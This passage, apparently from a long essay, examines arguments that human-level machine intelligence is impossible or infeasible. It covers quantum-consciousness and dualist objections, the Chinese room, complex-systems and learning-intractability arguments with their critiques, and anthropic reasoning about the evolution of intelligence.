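The physicist Max Tegmark argued in 2000 that the brain would destroy such superpositions far too quickly for them to play a part in thought. A superposition decoheres, or loses its distinctively quantum behaviour, when the system interacts with its surroundings, and the brain is warm and full of moving ions. Tegmark estimated decoherence times of about 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules and as little as 10⁻²⁰ seconds for neurons. The processes that neuroscientists associate with thought take between a thousandth and a tenth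 of a second, which is at least ten billion times his estimate for microtubules.

In a 2002 reply, Hameroff and the physicists Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski argued that Tegmark had analysed a different model, in which the superposed states were much further apart than Orch OR requires. After correcting for this and for the electrical properties of the proteins, they obtained coherence times of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. The original version of Orch OR required about 25 milliseconds, which is 250 to 2,500 times longer. They suggested that ordered water around the microtubules and energy from the cell's metabolism could make up the difference. In 2014 Penrose and Hameroff revised the theory so that much shorter periods of coherence would be enough. The 2002 reply weakens Tegmark's calculation as a refutation of Orch OR, but it is also an estimate, and it relies on protective mechanisms that experimenters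 would have to find in living neurons.

Two experiments published in 2024 bear on parts of the theory. Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules before exposing them to the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex that turns them upright, a standard sign of unconsciousness. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but they have many functions that involve no lasting superposition, and the drug could have worked through any of them. Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules emit ultraviolet light in a way that indicates a collective quantum effect. This emission is far briefer than the processes involved in thinking, and the experiment did not test whether it affects the firing of neurons.

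Wiest argued in a 2025 review that the evidence now supports a quantum account of consciousness based on microtubules. Bishop and Nasuto are sympathetic to non-computational theories, but their *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still describes Orch OR as highly contested. Neither of the 2024 experiments tested the claim that matters most here, that the collapse is uncomputable. Since conventional computers can in principle simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, evidence of long-lived superpositions in neurons would show only that the brain is harder to simulate than most neuroscientists suppose. To show that a computer could not simulate it at all, physicists would need evidence for Penrose's new account of collapse. Chalmers sees little reason to accept that account without the Gödel argument.

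If the whole theory were true, an ordinary computer could not reproduce everything that happens in a brain. It might still match people at particular tasks by other means, unless those tasks required uncomputable abilities. Engineers might also build a device without neurons that used the same kind of collapse. Campero and colleagues say that the force of the quantum objection depends on whether quantum computation counts as digital. If it does, the objection leaves room for digital consciousness; otherwise it probably rules it out, though a quantum device would still be a machine.

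### Interactive dualism

Penrose still treats the brain as a physical object, whereas interactive dualists hold that some aspects of the mind are nonphysical and affect what the brain does. Chalmers identifies this as the view on which human-level AI might be impossible, because people may be unable to emulate or create the nonphysical part. Dualists who think that consciousness is nonphysical but does not affect behaviour have no similar reason to expect a machine to perform worse than a person.

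The philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles developed the interactive view in the 1970s, and Eccles later worked out a mechanism with the physicist Friedrich Beck. When an electrical pulse reaches a synapse, the neuron may or may not release a packet of the chemical that carries the signal across. Eccles thought that this element of chance let the mind act on the brain without adding energy to it, as Bishop and Nasuto explain. The mind would only select among outcomes that physics already allowed. He and Beck proposed that mental units called "psychons", each linked to a bundle of about a hundred neurons in the cortex, changed the probability of release.

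Experimenters could look for the effects this proposal predicts. If a synapse normally released its chemical in response to 30 per cent of pulses, and a mind raised this to 40 per cent whenever a woman decided to move her arm, the synapse's physical condition would not explain the increase. The mind's influence might not show at any single synapse if the overall rate stayed at 30 per cent. But to move the arm, the mind would have to make many synapses release together more often than their shared physical causes would account for. Synaptic release is well known to involve chance, but this is not evidence of such coordination, because ordinary physical noise would also make release vary by chance.

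Scientists have explained a great deal of what neurons do by physical causes and have not needed a nonphysical one. This is stronger evidence against dualism than the fact that injuries, drugs and anaesthetics change how people think. Those changes show that the mind depends heavily on the brain, but a dualist can accept this, because brain damage would also hamper a nonphysical mind that acted through the brain. Even Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, doubts that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain in this way.

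Even interactive dualism would not rule out human-level machine intelligence. If psychons followed regular laws, a computer might calculate their effects. If they didn't, they might still attach to an artificial brain with the right organisation, as they presumably would to each newly developed human brain. Such a machine would be impossible only if the nonphysical influence were necessary for human-level performance, no computation could imitate it, and it never attached to anything people built. The evidence for chance at the synapse does not support these further claims.

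### The Chinese room and the lookup table

John Searle's best-known objection is that running a program is not enough for understanding, even if the machine performs as well as a person. In his 1980 thought experiment, Searle sits in a room with a rule book in English and a supply of Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The rules tell him how to match and arrange the characters by their shapes, and by following them he produces answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that a computer would not understand Chinese just by running the program either.

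Many critics replied that the whole system of man, rule book and characters understands Chinese, even if the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head without understanding a word of Chinese. Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs. As Bishop and Nasuto recount, Searle replied that the camera would only supply more symbols, which the man would still manipulate without knowing what they meant. Both of Searle's answers assume that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the arrangement does. Defenders of this systems reply reject that assumption and compare the man to a single component of a brain, such as a neuron, which doesn't understand Chinese even when the person does.

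The philosopher Ned Block described a machine with an even simpler internal process. Its programmers would list every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour, choose a good reply to each thing the interrogator might type, and store the results in an enormous table. The machine would find the entry that matches the conversation so far and type the stored reply. It would pass an hour-long version of Turing's test, but all the intelligence in its answers would have come from the programmers. Block used the example to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

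No one could build this machine. If the interrogator had only 1,000 sensible things to type at each of 30 turns, the table would need entries for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine has to generate its replies from far less stored information, so some of its processing has to work across many different conversations. Block's example refutes a definition of intelligence as nothing more than the right behaviour, but it is weak evidence that an actual machine with human-level abilities would lack intelligence as the table does. The table would also fail a test that lasted longer than its entries, or one that required the machine to learn a skill over several weeks.

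### What a behavioural definition leaves out

Defining intelligence by behaviour sets aside Searle's and Block's objections. This is reasonable if the question is what machines could do, since a system that designs medicines has the same effect on patients whether or not it understands chemistry. The definition covers what a system would do as well as what it has done. A program that passed an examination by memorising the answers therefore doesn't count as intelligent merely for passing, because it couldn't answer new questions.

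This means that a claim about human-level machine intelligence is not a claim about whether the machine understands or feels anything. Campero and colleagues discuss integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another. Under this theory, any system in which signals only travel forwards scores zero and is not conscious. Such a system can implement any input-output function, so it could in principle behave just like a conscious system. If the theory is correct, no behavioural test could establish whether switching a machine off would wrong it.

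Bishop and Nasuto give a recent example of how easily people confuse the two questions. In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins published an essay about his long conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and concluded from their subtlety and intelligence that Claude was conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that Dawkins had confused intelligence with consciousness, and that fluent language is no longer a reliable sign of experience because AI systems can produce it in other ways.

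Consciousness could still matter to performance. Awret reports Susan Greenfield's view that consciousness is crucial for understanding and wisdom. If that is true of every possible system, an unconscious machine will do worse than people at tasks that require understanding and wisdom. Researchers can test this prediction about behaviour without first deciding which machines are conscious. The Chinese room and Block's table do not support it, because both thought experiments assume faultless performance.

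### Bishop and Nasuto's critique of computationalism

Bishop and Nasuto bring many of these objections together and extend them. They argue that computation is a description observers apply to physical systems, and that consciousness depends on what a system physically is. Their simplest example is an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes the logical function AND if 5 volts stands for "true", but OR if 0 volts does. The physics does not determine which function it computes, so they conclude that computation cannot be what makes a system conscious.

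This may be a good argument about consciousness, but relabelling the voltages does not change them. If the gate helps control a lift, the lift stops at the same floor under either description. A computer's abilities depend on its circuits and the devices attached to it, which have physical effects whether or not anyone interprets them.

Bishop and Nasuto conclude that computation alone cannot produce artificial general intelligence, which they define as the full replication of human intelligence across all domains of life. They reason that consciousness may affect behaviour, and that computation cannot produce such effects because it is only a description. They cite Eccles's and Penrose's proposals as support, but claim only that such effects are possible. Even if consciousness does contribute to human behaviour, something else might do the same job in a machine, as a quartz crystal does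 the job of a pendulum in a clock.

Bishop and Nasuto also appeal to the biologist Robert Rosen, who held that organisms differ from mechanisms because they produce and maintain all of their own working parts. Aloisius Louie, his former student, developed a proof that this property is all or nothing, so a mechanism could not acquire it one component at a time. Bishop and Nasuto take this as a mathematical reason why computers cannot have some human capabilities. But the proof concerns how a system maintains itself. To draw a conclusion about performance, they would need to show that some cognitive task requires a system that makes its own parts, and they do not identify one.

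They also allow that a non-biological system could be conscious if it had the right self-maintaining physical organisation. Searle took a similar view in 1980, when he wrote that "only a machine could think" and counted brains among the machines. He thought an artificial system could have a mind if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and left it to scientists to find out what those powers are.

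## Objections that accept a physical brain but deny it can be modelled or learned

Someone can accept that the brain is wholly physical, and even that a computer could in principle simulate it, but still deny that people could ever produce the right program. Landgrebe and Smith argue in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of the system that produces human intelligence. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), grant that human thought may be a form of computation, but claim that learning to reproduce it from examples would take an unrealistic amount of time.

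### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they do not claim that anything non-physical happens in the brain. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
3. Nobody can construct an adequate model of the behaviour of such a system.
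4. Therefore no computer program can match human intelligence.

Faster hardware would not help, in their view, because people would still lack the model.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. The philosopher Jonathan Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) lists seven features that the book attributes to complex systems. Their parts and boundaries change over time, different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. An outside supply of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium. They also depend on their context, behave chaotically and are non-ergodic, a term explained below. Living things have all seven features. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as simple engineered devices, whose behaviour people can predict from equations.

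A model is "adequate" in their sense if it is accurate enough for its purpose, so it can be an approximation. They also require it to be "synoptic", meaning that engineers could use it to build the system or emulate its behaviour.

The book's short argument for the third premise is that a program running on a computer is a process in a logic system, so it can model only other logic systems. Simon replies that this confuses the machine that runs a model with the thing modelled. He points to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a few fixed rules about their neighbours. The rules are simple, but people still have to run the program to see what a pattern will do. If an "adequate model" had to predict a system's behaviour without fully simulating it, complex systems might have no adequate models, but a computer could still simulate them.

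Landgrebe and Smith support the premise mainly with a survey of existing mathematical methods, which they find unable to model complex systems fully. Simon accepts the premise for the sake of argument and attacks later steps. A survey of known methods is weak evidence about methods not yet invented. As the computer scientist William Rapaport argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), it shows at most that human-level AI is practically impossible with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. He adds that a perfect model may be unnecessary, but this point is less damaging, because an adequate model need not be perfect.

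### Non-ergodic processes

Suppose that some quantity varies randomly over time. Its time average is the average along one history, followed for as long as possible. Its ensemble average is the average over all possible histories at a given moment. The process is ergodic with respect to that quantity if the two agree:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the time average of X, and E[X] is its ensemble average. Rolling a fair die is ergodic in this sense, because one die rolled many times and many dice rolled once both give an average close to 3.5. A process is non-ergodic if its time average does not settle, or settles on a value different from the ensemble average.

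Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player flips a fair coin and their wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if they win or 0.6 if they lose. Average wealth across players grows by 5 per cent a round (½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05). But a player who wins once and loses once has only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

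If four players each start with £100 and each gets a different one of the four possible results of two tosses, they end with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average has risen to £110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about £13,150, but a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has about 52 pence. Only about one player in seven finishes ahead, and a few very large fortunes account for the high average.

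Landgrebe and Smith think that non-ergodicity undermines machine learning. In training, a program f receives examples, each consisting of an input x and a correct answer y. Its average error on n examples is

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Engineers use this figure to estimate the error on new cases. The estimate is reliable only if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the new cases will always come from a different distribution. A program's excellent results in training and testing therefore cannot guarantee that it will do well later.

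The program could still succeed without a guarantee. The gamble, for example, is non-ergodic, yet people can model it and learn about it from a single history. A program given one player's results for 100 rounds would find that each round multiplied the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, about equally often. It could then calculate both averages and give the right odds for fortunes much larger than any in its data.

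Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which lack its recurrent patterns. But that makes irregularity the obstacle, and a process can be non-ergodic without being too irregular to learn. They would have to show that the human behaviour that matters for intelligence has too few patterns to be learned. They grant that language models have learned mostly correct syntax, so at least one complicated human ability has enough patterns.

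### Universal approximation and universal simulation

Defenders of AI sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error ε > 0, there is a neural network with a single hidden layer whose output g(x) satisfies |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in the set. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network could therefore represent it.

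Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves only that a suitable network exists, and that engineers may have no way of finding it by training on finite data. This is correct, so the theorem supports a claim about possibility but does not supply a method.

They also object that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded sets of inputs, whereas the world keeps changing and a person's behaviour may not follow any stable function. This objection is less convincing, because the function's inputs can include a person's past. A woman who learns that a road has closed may give a driver different directions than she did before, but a fixed function could still connect everything she has experienced with what she says next. The set of inputs can also be bounded, because she receives a finite amount of information in her life. The function might be far too complicated for anyone to learn,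 but that is again a question of how difficult training is.

A more ambitious defence relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system, and therefore a brain. Landgrebe and Smith doubt the principle, and they also reply that the simulation would need information nobody can obtain. Engineers would have to specify the brain's Hamiltonian, the expression for its energy that determines how its quantum state changes. They would also need the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and would have to include the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information.

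This is a good reason not to expect a particle-by-particle simulation, although the brain's thermal noise suggests that an emulation could leave out most of that detail. It also limits what Landgrebe and Smith can conclude. They say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics could not be computed if they were known, and they accept that "in-principle simulability" is compatible with their position. They call human-level AI mathematically impossible, but in the terms used here their argument is that people cannot build it, and it gives no reason to think the laws of nature forbid it.

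### Whether a machine needs these models

Even as a claim about what people can build, the argument assumes that engineers must model a whole system to match one of its capacities. Landgrebe and Smith support this by pointing out that brain disease and psychoactive drugs impair the brain even though they disturb only part of its workings. But these cases show only that the human brain depends on its parts. A petrol engine runs badly when one spark plug fails, but an electric motor can drive a car without any. A human-level machine has to perform as well as a person, and it may be able to do so using little of what happens in a brain.

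Even a copy of a brain would not have to follow the exact history of one particular brain. Simon distinguishes emulating an individual brain from emulating a brain of the same type, and chaos and missing measurements are mainly obstacles to emulating an individual brain.

Engineers also do not have to write down a model before they build a system, because they can train a general network on data. Landgrebe and Smith regard the trained network as a huge implicit model, and deny that training could ever capture human intelligence as a whole. They predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences absent from their training material when the tests are constantly renewed. Researchers can test this prediction, and Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that current models achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests designed to exclude training material.

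They also appear to require a machine to forecast its environment better than people do. They say that an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, because it would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system. That is true, but the original brain is not such a model either. A woman who cannot predict next month's weather can still look at the sky and decide to take an umbrella. An exact simulation of her brain would make the same decision given the same information, and human-level intelligence requires nothing more.

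Simon develops this point by reconstructing what he calls the coping argument, though Landgrebe and Smith do not accept it as their own:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational models.
2. People cope with the world.
3. If human brains were computers, people would cope only if they had such models of some of those systems.
4. Therefore human brains are not computers.

He replies that "coping" is ambiguous. If it means performing as well as someone with adequate models of the environment, people do not cope, since they cannot consistently beat the stock market or predict the weather a month ahead. If it means something less demanding, a computer might also cope without such models. Approximations are often good enough. For example, NASA brought samples back from an asteroid 200 million miles away, even though the equations for several bodies attracting one another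 generally have no closed-form solution.

The good regulator theorem, a result in control theory, gives the third premise less support than it might seem to. It is often summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, points out that it applies only to optimal control, and specifically to the simplest optimal regulators. A regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A simple thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable without modelling the weather or the people who open the windows.

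Landgrebe and Smith could still insist that people have something machines will lack. They define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to a situation it is unprepared for. But they are materialists, so they must accept that some physical process gives the brain this ability, and that the process arose before anyone could model it. People may be unable to produce a similar process, but the lack of a mathematical model does not show that they are.

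### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues criticise one method, machine learning from human data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who observes what people do in many situations and looks for a program that behaves similarly. They call this task AI-by-Learning and claim to prove that it is intractable.

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². When n doubles from 50 to 100, n² grows by a factor of four, but 2ⁿ grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps may therefore work on small inputs and be useless on larger ones. Van Rooij and colleagues show that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a tractable method. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved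 it, so the theorem's conclusion depends on this conjecture.

In the formal version, each situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set of those that people might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D of situations and human behaviours. She must then have a reasonable chance of finding a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, such that

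Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 16 possible behaviours and people might do 2 of them, guessing succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time. The program has to beat that rate by ε(n), a margin that may shrink as situations become longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Van Rooij and colleagues chose this low standard deliberately. They also give Dr Ingenia unbiased, error-free data, the use of any present or future learning method, and an assurance that a suitable program exists. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so van Rooij and colleagues infer that the real task must be at least as hard as hers.

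Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone can draw as many examples as they like, each consisting of a string of bits and a label of 0 or 1. They know that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program predicts the labels noticeably better than chance, and they have to work out which. Although the two possibilities are very different, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable.

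The rest of the proof shows that a tractable method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that a learning method M solves AI-by-Learning tractably.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on new examples. Repeat the whole process enough times to make a misleading result unlikely, and keep the best program.
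4. If this program clearly predicts better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, at least some runs of M should find a program that beats chance. If no short program can beat chance, no run of M can find one. The procedure would therefore give the right answer with high probability in a tractable number of steps. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such M exists.

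Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-level AI is possible in principle but infeasible in practice, and that any systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys". They argue that dividing the work into smaller tasks wouldn't help, because tractably modelling each human capacity and then combining the models would amount to a tractable method for the whole, which they say is ruled out. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that van Rooij called human-level AI "impossible". The theorem wouldn't justify that word even if the conclusion about learning were correct.

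### Whether human behaviour is a hard case

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that van Rooij and colleagues' proof uses D in two senses. They introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, the method M must work on any distribution from which a computer can efficiently generate examples. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail on some of those other distributions. The contradiction therefore rules out a method that can learn every such distribution, but not one that can learn human behaviour.

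The difference matters because human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and people writing letters mostly produce grammatical sentences. Such facts exclude most conceivable distributions before learning begins. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has emphasised that the proof covers only distributions from which a computer can efficiently generate examples. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still admits distributions unlike anything people produce, such as those full of ungrammatical strings.

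He compares the mistake to a familiar one about the satisfiability problem (SAT), the task of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. SAT is NP-complete, so probably no method solves every case quickly, but a quick method exists for cases where each condition involves at most two variables. Showing that a particular case is hard therefore requires examining its structure, not just noting that it belongs to a family with hard members.

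Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would work if "human-like AI" were replaced throughout by "image recognition on ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. It would then show that learning to classify those images is intractable, although Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network to do so in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that ImageNet photographs are of limited size and that their theorem allows success on small problems. But that reply would not answer Guerzhoy's simpler example, in which the proof would rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. That task remains easy however large the image becomes.

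Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. But current language models often answer ordinary questions sensibly, which a random string of 100 characters almost never does, so on such questions they already do far better than chance. Their advantage might disappear in sufficiently complicated situations, but the proof doesn't show that it will, because it contains no facts about human behaviour that would distinguish that behaviour from an easily learned distribution.

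Whether a learner succeeds also depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions that lead it to prefer some patterns to others. The convolutional networks that succeeded on ImageNet treat a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in an image, which suits photographs. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. But as Brcic and Yampolskiy explain, this result assumes that every problem is equally likely, and a method can do better when the problems it meets share some structure. Children learn to behave like the people around them without mastering every conceivable distribution, presumably because they start with suitable biases. Guerzhoy allows that engineers may never find equally good ones.

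He thinks someone could try to repair the proof, although he doesn't claim that a repair is possible. A repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and an argument that learning this behaviour is hard. One could argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so their behaviour must include hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that people have this ability, though their proof doesn't require it.

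Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is limited. If they write down the intermediate steps, and the training data include those steps, the algorithm may become much easier to learn. If the data leave the steps out, the problem may be hard only because someone has hidden the relevant information. For example, no program could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key used only once. Other people couldn't predict them either, so the program's failure wouldn't show that it fell short of human level.

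Guerzhoy has not proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. A repaired theorem would be important evidence about the difficulty of machine learning, but it would apply only to methods that start from examples of human behaviour. An engineer who scanned a brain would have information about the mechanism that produces the behaviour, which Dr Ingenia's examples do not contain.

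## What the evolution of human intelligence shows

Human intelligence arose without anyone designing it. Moravec and Chalmers both infer from this that people should be able to produce something comparable, and much faster than evolution did. Moravec wrote that the intelligent animals evolution has produced "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order", as Shulman and Bostrom quote him. Chalmers sets out the argument in steps:

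1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers supports the conditional premise with much the same argument that Turing gave for hoping to outpace evolution with a child machine. People can plan ahead, unlike evolution, so in principle they should need less time to produce intelligence.

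Chalmers notes that the argument could be resisted by holding that evolution needed help from a superintelligence, some nonmechanical process, a history too complex to duplicate, or enormous luck. He therefore suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the conditional premise easier to accept, but anyone who thinks that human intelligence took extraordinary luck will still deny the other premise, that evolution produced it nonmiraculously.

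### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish between using evolution as evidence of how difficult the problem is and proposing to repeat evolution on a computer. They call the former the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to do so.
3. If the task is non-hard for evolution, engineers will not find it extremely difficult to build a human-level machine.
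4. If building one is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably succeed before too long.
5. Therefore engineers will build a human-level machine before long.

This version makes no assumption about the engineers' method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the two premises about evolution but replaces the two about engineers with a claim about computing power. The claim is that computers will soon be fast enough to match, within a human timescale, all the natural selection that led to human intelligence. People could then use evolutionary search to produce human-level systems.

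Both versions depend on the claim that the task was non-hard for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom explain the term by contrasting two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, workable designs are rare, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence.

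### The observation selection effect

The evolution of intelligence on Earth, the one planet whose history people know well, is not grounds for dismissing Hard Intelligence, because people could not have found themselves on a planet where evolution had failed to produce it. If the universe is large enough to contain any successes, every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only places with observers can be observed from within.

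Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compare intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, which is good evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve, because people could easily have evolved on a planet without it. The same inference about intelligence is suspect, because any people would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, however hard that was.

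The physicist Brandon Carter made the point about the origin of life in 1983. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) sets out his reasoning in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Carter held that people were bound to find life on Earth whether life starts easily or not, so the probability of this observation is 1 on either hypothesis:

P(easy | life on Earth) = 1 × P(easy) / [1 × P(easy) + 1 × P(hard)] = P(easy)

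The observation therefore leaves the original probability unchanged.

According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), a researcher named Whitmire has objected that Carter falls into the "problem of old evidence". If a known fact had a probability of 1 on every theory, it could not support any of them. Yet physicists rightly think that an oddity in Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory of general relativity, even though astronomers had known about it long before. Whitmire concludes that one should ask how probable life on Earth was before it arose. That probability is higher if life starts easily, so the existence of life on Earth is evidence that it does.

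This shows that a fact can be useful evidence even when people already know it. But Carter had another reason for setting the probability to 1. Astronomers could have measured a different orbit for Mercury, whereas nobody could have been on Earth to record that life never began there. Whitmire's objection succeeds only if observers don't need to allow for this difference, and philosophers disagree about what allowance they should make.

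### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading rules with an example they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. Suppose you are one of them and discover that your room is among the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

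Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which here means everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because you would exist in some room either way. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 per cent of people are. The probability of heads therefore rises to

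(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101,

or about 99 per cent.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it produces a hundred times as many people. Your room number then favours heads by a hundred to one. These adjustments cancel out, so you should think heads and tails equally likely.

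What human evolution shows depends on what each rule implies before anyone looks at a room number. If the reference class for SSA is all evolved civilisations, every member finds that evolution succeeded on its own planet, whether success is common or rare. The bare fact that people evolved therefore does not favour Non-hard over Hard Intelligence. Under SIA it favours Non-hard Intelligence overwhelmingly, because that scenario contains 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

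Shulman gives an example that makes SIA attractive. A radio show tosses a coin and telephones one random number if it lands heads, or a hundred random numbers if it lands tails. If your telephone rings, tails is more likely. SIA treats existing rather like receiving the call. A critic can reply that the people who were not called still exist and could have noticed that their telephones did not ring, unlike people who were never created.

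SIA also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. If you give any positive probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like yourself, under SIA you must become certain of it. A weakness of SSA is that its answers can depend on the choice of reference class. If the class in the coin toss includes only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at one half.

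Even under SIA, intelligence need not evolve as easily as possible. SIA favours hypotheses under which more observers find that intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to arise on their planet and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, fewer civilisations might be in that position. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system but makes Hard Intelligence negligibly probable. Someone who accepts SSA instead needs evidence that the selection effect does not distort.

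### Intelligence in other animals

Any ability that human intelligence required must have evolved at least once among human ancestors, or humans would not be here to study it. This selection effect does not guarantee that the same ability also evolved in another lineage. Convergent evolution, in which lineages independently develop similar traits, is therefore evidence that a trait is not extremely hard to evolve.

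The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and communicate by visual signals. Crows and ravens, whose lineage split from the human one about 300 million years ago, make tools. A captive crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split off about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

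Moravec placed great weight on such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain more cautiously why they matter. The probability that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of the probabilities of each way it could be hard. One possibility was that the step from a worm's nervous system to memory, flexible learning and tool use needed incredible luck. Several lineages took this step, so that possibility is now unlikely, which lowers the overall probability that intelligence is hard to evolve.

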